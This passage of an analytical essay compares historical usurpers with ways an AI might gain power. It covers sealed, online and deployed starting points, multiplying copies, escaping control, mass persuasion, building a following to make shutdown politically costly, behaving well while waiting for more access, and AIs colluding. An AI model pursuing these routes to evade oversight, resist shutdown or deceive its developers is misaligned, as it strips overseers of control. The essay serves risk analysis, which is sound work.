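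These studies all concern people who already held office. They are good evidence that an autocrat's character greatly affects the country, which makes the wrong person's rise more dangerous, but they don't show that talent lifts people into office. The most useful evidence on that question comes from people who tried more than once in different conditions, such as de Soto in Peru and Florida, and Albuquerque in his two attempts at Goa. For both men, the result changed with the opposition they faced. Talent still mattered among people with the same opportunity. Other nationalist speakers in Munich could appeal to the same angry public as Hitler, but they drew smaller crowds. A more talented actor could probably have used some opportunities that these people missed, but nobody knows how many there were.

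## Where the comparison with an unempowered AI holds and where it fails

De Soto knew how to take over an empire, but Florida had none for him to take. An AI could likewise lack something the human actors relied on, and Premise 4 of the precedent argument assumes that it would not. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* takes this for granted when it reasons from Cortés's small force to a superintelligence that has few direct resources but can steer human institutions wherever it likes. Cortés's men had advantages that an AI might lack. They could hold land, marry into local families and retreat to an ally, and they could not be switched off.

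### Three starting points

How much an AI would lack depends on where it starts. A *sealed* AI can only exchange text with a few people. An *online* AI can also use the internet, but nobody has given it money or a job. A *deployed* AI has tasks from a company, a government or a private user, and tools for doing them, such as an email account or a budget.

| Starting point | Nearest human cases | What those people had that the AI lacks |
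|---|---|---|
| Sealed, text only | imprisoned gang leaders | a hold over people who expect to join them in jail |
| Online, no resources | Nakamoto, Reis | an existence that did not depend on someone else's computer |
| Deployed with tasks and tools | Albuquerque as governor, Stalin as general secretary | a legal right to the office |

Guards watch a gang leader in prison much as developers watch a sealed AI, and the leader and the AI can each act outside only through other people. But drug dealers pay the Mexican Mafia because they expect to end up in a jail it controls. A sealed AI has no such threat to use, so it would have to rely on being useful or persuasive to the people who talk to it. Öcalan could influence thousands of fighters from his cell, but they had followed him for two decades before his capture.

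An online AI would be more like Nakamoto, whom nobody needed to see, or Reis, who got banknotes from a printer he never met. But either of them could have stopped for a year and started again. The AI runs on computers that somebody owns and pays for, so it would need a host or an income just to keep running.

A deployed AI already has some power, because someone with the authority to give it access has done so. That access may be trivial, such as the ability to book flights, or it may include a company's software and accounts. If the AI used it for something nobody intended, it would be seizing power from a position of granted authority, like a colonel who attempts a coup. About half of coup attempts succeed, so such an AI might be more dangerous than one with no access. But its success would not show that an AI could gain power without being given any first, and the people who gave it access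 could have given it less.

### Bodies, legal standing and patrons

Voigt had to appear in person in his captain's uniform, and Cortés could own ships and found a town. An AI has no body and generally cannot legally own property or sign contracts in its own name.

An AI's lack of legal standing is an obstacle, but probably not a decisive one. Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes post that AIs could have human allies who own property and make purchases for them. Marang did something similar for Reis when he met Sir William in London.

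It would still be hard for the AI to control the people who acted for it. If it kept money in an associate's name, the associate would legally own the money, and the AI could not sue for it. Criminals have the same problem. The PCC deals with it by keeping records of bad debts and being able to hurt people. Reis's partners stayed with him because they were all getting rich. An AI with no other power would have to remain useful, which works only while the associate wants more help.

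An AI would find a patron more easily than most of the people in these cases did, because companies and governments already spend heavily on building and using capable systems. But its developer would have more control over it than any king had over a conqueror. Developers can, though imperfectly, test an AI in thousands of invented situations before deploying it and retrain it afterwards to change its goals. Manuel could dismiss Albuquerque, but he could not test him this way before sending him to India or retrain him afterwards.

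Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a human could use AI systems to take over a country. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but a ruler could replace them with AI systems loyal to one person. The small actor would then be a human, most likely a head of state, a military officer or the leader of an AI project. Forethought adds that if the AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, the human's coup might succeed until they seized power themselves. Papen made a similar mistake when he thought he had hired Hitler. This route to AI takeover is plausible, but the AI would get most of its power from its human patron.

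### Promises an ally could believe

Allies also have to believe the newcomer's offer. A Tlaxcalan lord could guess what the Spaniards wanted, because he wanted land, wealth and safety too, and he could see that they needed his soldiers. An AI's human allies might know much less about its goals, or about whether it would still need them after it won.

The worse off potential allies are, the less they need to trust a newcomer before joining it. Suppose a faction values a shared victory at 100, gets nothing if the alliance loses or the newcomer breaks its promises, and thinks the alliance has an even chance of winning. Joining is then worth 50 multiplied by the chance that the newcomer keeps its word. If staying out is worth 20, the faction should join only if it thinks that chance is at least 40 percent. If staying out is worth 5, a 10 percent chance is enough.

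A desperate faction can therefore accept an ally it barely trusts. Tlaxcala, which was slowly losing to the Aztecs, was almost that desperate. Most governments and companies today have much more to lose, but a country losing a war or a party facing ruin might risk allying with an AI.

An AI might also earn a reputation for honesty faster than a person could, because it could make and keep many small agreements at once. But if it kept its promises while it needed partners, that would be weak evidence of what it would do once it no longer needed them. The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to trust Cortés during the war but still ended up under Spanish rule.

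### Surviving a first defeat

Cortés lost hundreds of men in one night, Pizarro needed three voyages, and Hitler went to prison after his failed coup. All three recovered because their opponents either could not reach them or treated them leniently.

An AI running on its opponents' computers might not get a second chance. If developers notice a serious failure, they can stop the system, study the records of what it did and train it differently. They could do this far faster than Velázquez responded to Cortés. The army Velázquez sent after him reached Mexico fourteen months after Cortés had left Cuba.

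A developer can shut down its AI faster than most historical defenders could stop an opponent, but someone still has to give the order. Hindenburg could have dismissed Hitler with a signature and never did. A developer can also stop only the copies it runs itself, and some developers publish their models for anyone to run. Turning off AI more broadly would be expensive for everyone who relies on it. The forum post *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* rates how unthinkable it would now be to shut AI down or severely restrict it at 8 out of 10. This is one person's guess, but companies could plausibly hesitate.

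Even an AI that nobody suspected might have little time. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, the host Rob Wiblin said that a newer model might replace an AI before it had a good opportunity to take power, and that the AI could not know whether its successor would share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this might create a deadline. An AI whose developer will retire it within months can't wait for years, as Lenin did abroad. The deadline could lead it to act before it is ready, making it more likely to fail and alert people to the danger.

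### Copies

An AI differs from Cortés in that developers can copy it. Karnofsky's argument in Cold Takes relies on the fact that training an AI takes much more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computers used for training could then run copies for a combined 10¹⁶ seconds, enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces.

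Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run one to ten billion copies of its AI if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Both estimates depend on uncertain assumptions about hardware, but even if they are 100 times too high, the company would still have a workforce of millions.

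Karnofsky thinks the danger comes from a population of AI copies rather than a small actor. He compares this population to a huge number of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. But he expects people to create most of the copies, because the copies would be profitable workers. So humans would have given this population its computers, and probably much of its access.

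Karnofsky also considers a world in which people allow only a few human-level AIs. Borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, he compares this world to dry tinder waiting for sparks, because anyone who can pay for enough computing power can run many AIs. An AI that escaped control and earned money might therefore multiply. This is Karnofsky's best argument that an AI could take over from an unempowered start. Conquerors similarly grew by gaining allies, but an AI might not have to persuade its copies to join. Copies with the same goals might also avoid quarrels like those that destroyed the Pizarros and split the Taiping.

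However, copies of an AI also share weaknesses. A developer that learns to recognize bad behaviour in one copy can look for it in all of them, then retrain or withdraw them together. If a hundred copies made the same attempt, discovering one could expose the rest, which would be less likely with a hundred independent plotters.

AIs from different companies would be harder to deal with all at once, but they might also find it harder to cooperate. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky guessed that coordination could be one of their main obstacles, but he also thought people would be in serious trouble if nearly all AIs wanted to take over, even for different reasons. The siege of Tenochtitlan supports the second point, since the peoples who attacked the city had different aims and still destroyed it.

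### Speed and knowledge

Forethought expects advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. That speed would help most when defenders have little time to react. Voigt got away because nobody checked his story for a few hours, and an impostor who thought faster might need only minutes.

Speed would help an AI much less when it had to wait for other people. Even if Reis had written his forged letters in an afternoon, Waterlow would still have needed weeks to print the notes. Tlaxcala's kings took days to decide whether to spare the Spaniards, and faster thinking by Cortés would not have shortened their argument by much. An AI that needed votes, factories or soldiers would face similar delays.

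An AI would also know far more than any of these people. Developers train AI systems on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, including accounts of all these cases. Pizarro could copy Cortés because he knew what Cortés had done, and an AI could learn in the same way by comparing hundreds of conquests and frauds.

An AI's opponents can read the same history books it has read and ask their own AI systems about them. General knowledge also can't replace local information. De Soto had read the story of Narváez's survivors but still failed, and Albuquerque did best where local people told him about the defences. An online AI could find out a great deal about a modern country, but much of what decides a struggle for power is not written down, such as which general would refuse an order.

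Politics also gives slow and unclear feedback. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Taking over a country is an extremely open-ended task. The gap could close, though, so it is a reason to doubt only what current systems could do.

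### New technology

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI's ability to invent worries him more than its ability to persuade. He thinks that having more resources and defending one's own territory are usually advantages in a conflict, and humans would start with both. Better technology can overcome these advantages, as when a few attackers have guns and the defenders have none. He would therefore worry most about AIs that are each as capable as a good human researcher but are more numerous, cheaper and faster.

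A large military advantage explains the conquest of the Americas better than a small edge in cunning does. Pizarro's men had steel and horses, which nobody in Peru had. But they brought these with them, whereas an AI would have to invent new weapons and get someone to build and test them. It would need laboratories, materials and probably workers, so this route too seems most likely for an AI that people have already trusted with research.

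### Conversations with millions of people

Hitler spoke to about 10,000 people at a time, and they all heard the same speech. An AI could talk with each person separately and answer their particular objections.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI already is in such conversations. British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people shifted opinions by 4.7 points and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, a larger gap than the one between debaters and ordinary people. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

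The debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters, so its lead came from the extra information. This advantage might be smaller in a spoken conversation, where both sides take turns at the speed of speech.

Persuading a large population also involves getting people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates the "receive" step, in which the message reaches someone, from the "accept" step, in which it changes their mind. Hackenburg's volunteers had agreed to take part, so the experiment tested only acceptance. A popular chatbot already has an audience, but only because a company built the service and attracted users. An online AI with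 no resources would have to find its own audience, as Nakamoto did.

Warnings can also make an AI less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy issues studied, by at least an estimated 2 points on each. If an AI tried to win over a whole population, telling people what it was doing would therefore be a partial defence. But the study concerned opinions on policy, so it doesn't show whether a warning would weaken loyalty to a movement that people had belonged to for years.

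Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already objected to a test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. The same objection applies to the donations that Hackenburg and his colleagues measured, so the prediction has not been refuted.

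The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo and Alexander, disagrees. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that persuasion may have a limit but sees no reason to put it at the human level. The paper argues, much as Alexander does on his blog, that larger populations keep producing more charismatic people. The debating results support the group's position on ordinary persuasion.

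But history suggests that a takeover may not require anyone to act against what they see as their interest. Papen thought a Hitler government would serve him, the Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs, and the nobles who accepted the false Dmitry wanted the Godunovs gone. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits of persuasion, an AI could still find people with their own reasons to help it.

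### Whether a following would come first

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes an AI that can influence beliefs on a large scale but can't take physical control without a serious risk of shutdown. The post argues that such an AI would first try to gain enough supporters to make shutdown politically difficult. Some might sincerely admire it while others profited from it, as in most successful political movements.

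The nearest precedents are Hong, whose followers protected him from arrest, and the Church of Scientology, which made it expensive for the tax authorities to keep refusing an exemption. But Hong needed Feng to win the villagers' trust and a local war to turn them into an army. The argument also holds only if AI stays at this intermediate level for a long time and only one AI or a few are in a position to try. If there were many capable AIs, one might find a quicker route. The post gives the second condition a score of 2 out of 10 at present.

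Something similar has already happened on a small scale. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o sought this campaign. The model was warm and flattering, and users who had grown attached to it apparently acted on their own. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, so the campaign delayed the removal by about six months.

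Karnofsky takes this kind of attachment seriously, although he told 80,000 Hours that the danger of AI persuading strangers is overrated. He noted that political campaigns spend huge sums trying to change votes, with very small effects. A companion that someone has talked to every day for years is better placed to persuade them, as Feng was after living among the villagers. Karnofsky suggested that AIs might gain sympathy by telling human friends that people treat AIs unfairly. He therefore wants developers to monitor relationships between people and AIs, and to treat AIs as well as they can so that there is less to complain about.

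### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. They point out that people today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because of knowledge and tools. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they don't think this has to make it more powerful. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume it will gain power, so they try to make sure it has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining so much power, for example by giving each system only the access it needs for its task.

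The historical cases give Narayanan and Kapoor considerable support, since almost everyone who rose from a weak position used power that an institution or patron had given them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test an AI on less important work before trusting it with anything critical. Defenders will also have their own AI, which can look for weaknesses in their systems and help detect deception by other AIs.

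Forces similar to an opponent's are useful only if they stay loyal. Velázquez sent an army of Spaniards against Cortés, but most of the soldiers joined Cortés. Karnofsky makes a similar point in reply to the idea of a balance of power among AIs. AIs that preferred one another to humans might cooperate instead of keeping each other in check, though nobody yet knows how likely that is.

The AI Futures Project objects that the most aggressive users, not cautious organizations, will decide how quickly AI gains power. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without any plan by their hospitals, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. These figures show rapid adoption, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for advice still makes the decision. The figures are better evidence that AI is gaining influence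 than that it is gaining authority, though people who rely on advice for years may stop checking it.

The AI Futures Project accepts that restricting AI systems would work in the early stages but doubts that restrictions would contain a superintelligence. It compares the problem to computer security, where ordinary precautions stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. This comparison partly assumes what it needs to prove, because Mossad has trained agents, a large budget and a state that protects them, and an unempowered AI would have none of these. The comparison fits much better once an AI has acquired its own resources.

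Testing is also less reassuring if an AI knows that good behaviour will earn it more access. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for a hostile AI might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize this problem but regard it as an engineering one, partly because developers can examine an AI's internal workings. Bavarian officials could not examine Hitler this way. They lifted his speaking ban in 1927 after two years in which he had promised to obey the law and his party had looked harmless. Developers are better placed, but their methods for finding out what an AI wants are still unreliable, and they face commercial pressure to trust it sooner.

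In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues treat giving AI good goals as one defence among many and call for more work on resilience, the ability to limit the damage when a defence fails. They also regard existing institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs reform. The Bank of Portugal failed to prevent Reis's fraud, but it limited the damage by exchanging the illicit notes along with its own, which was possible because the fraud was still small enough to pay for. An AI takeover would by definition be irreversible, so resilience would have to work before the takeover was complete.
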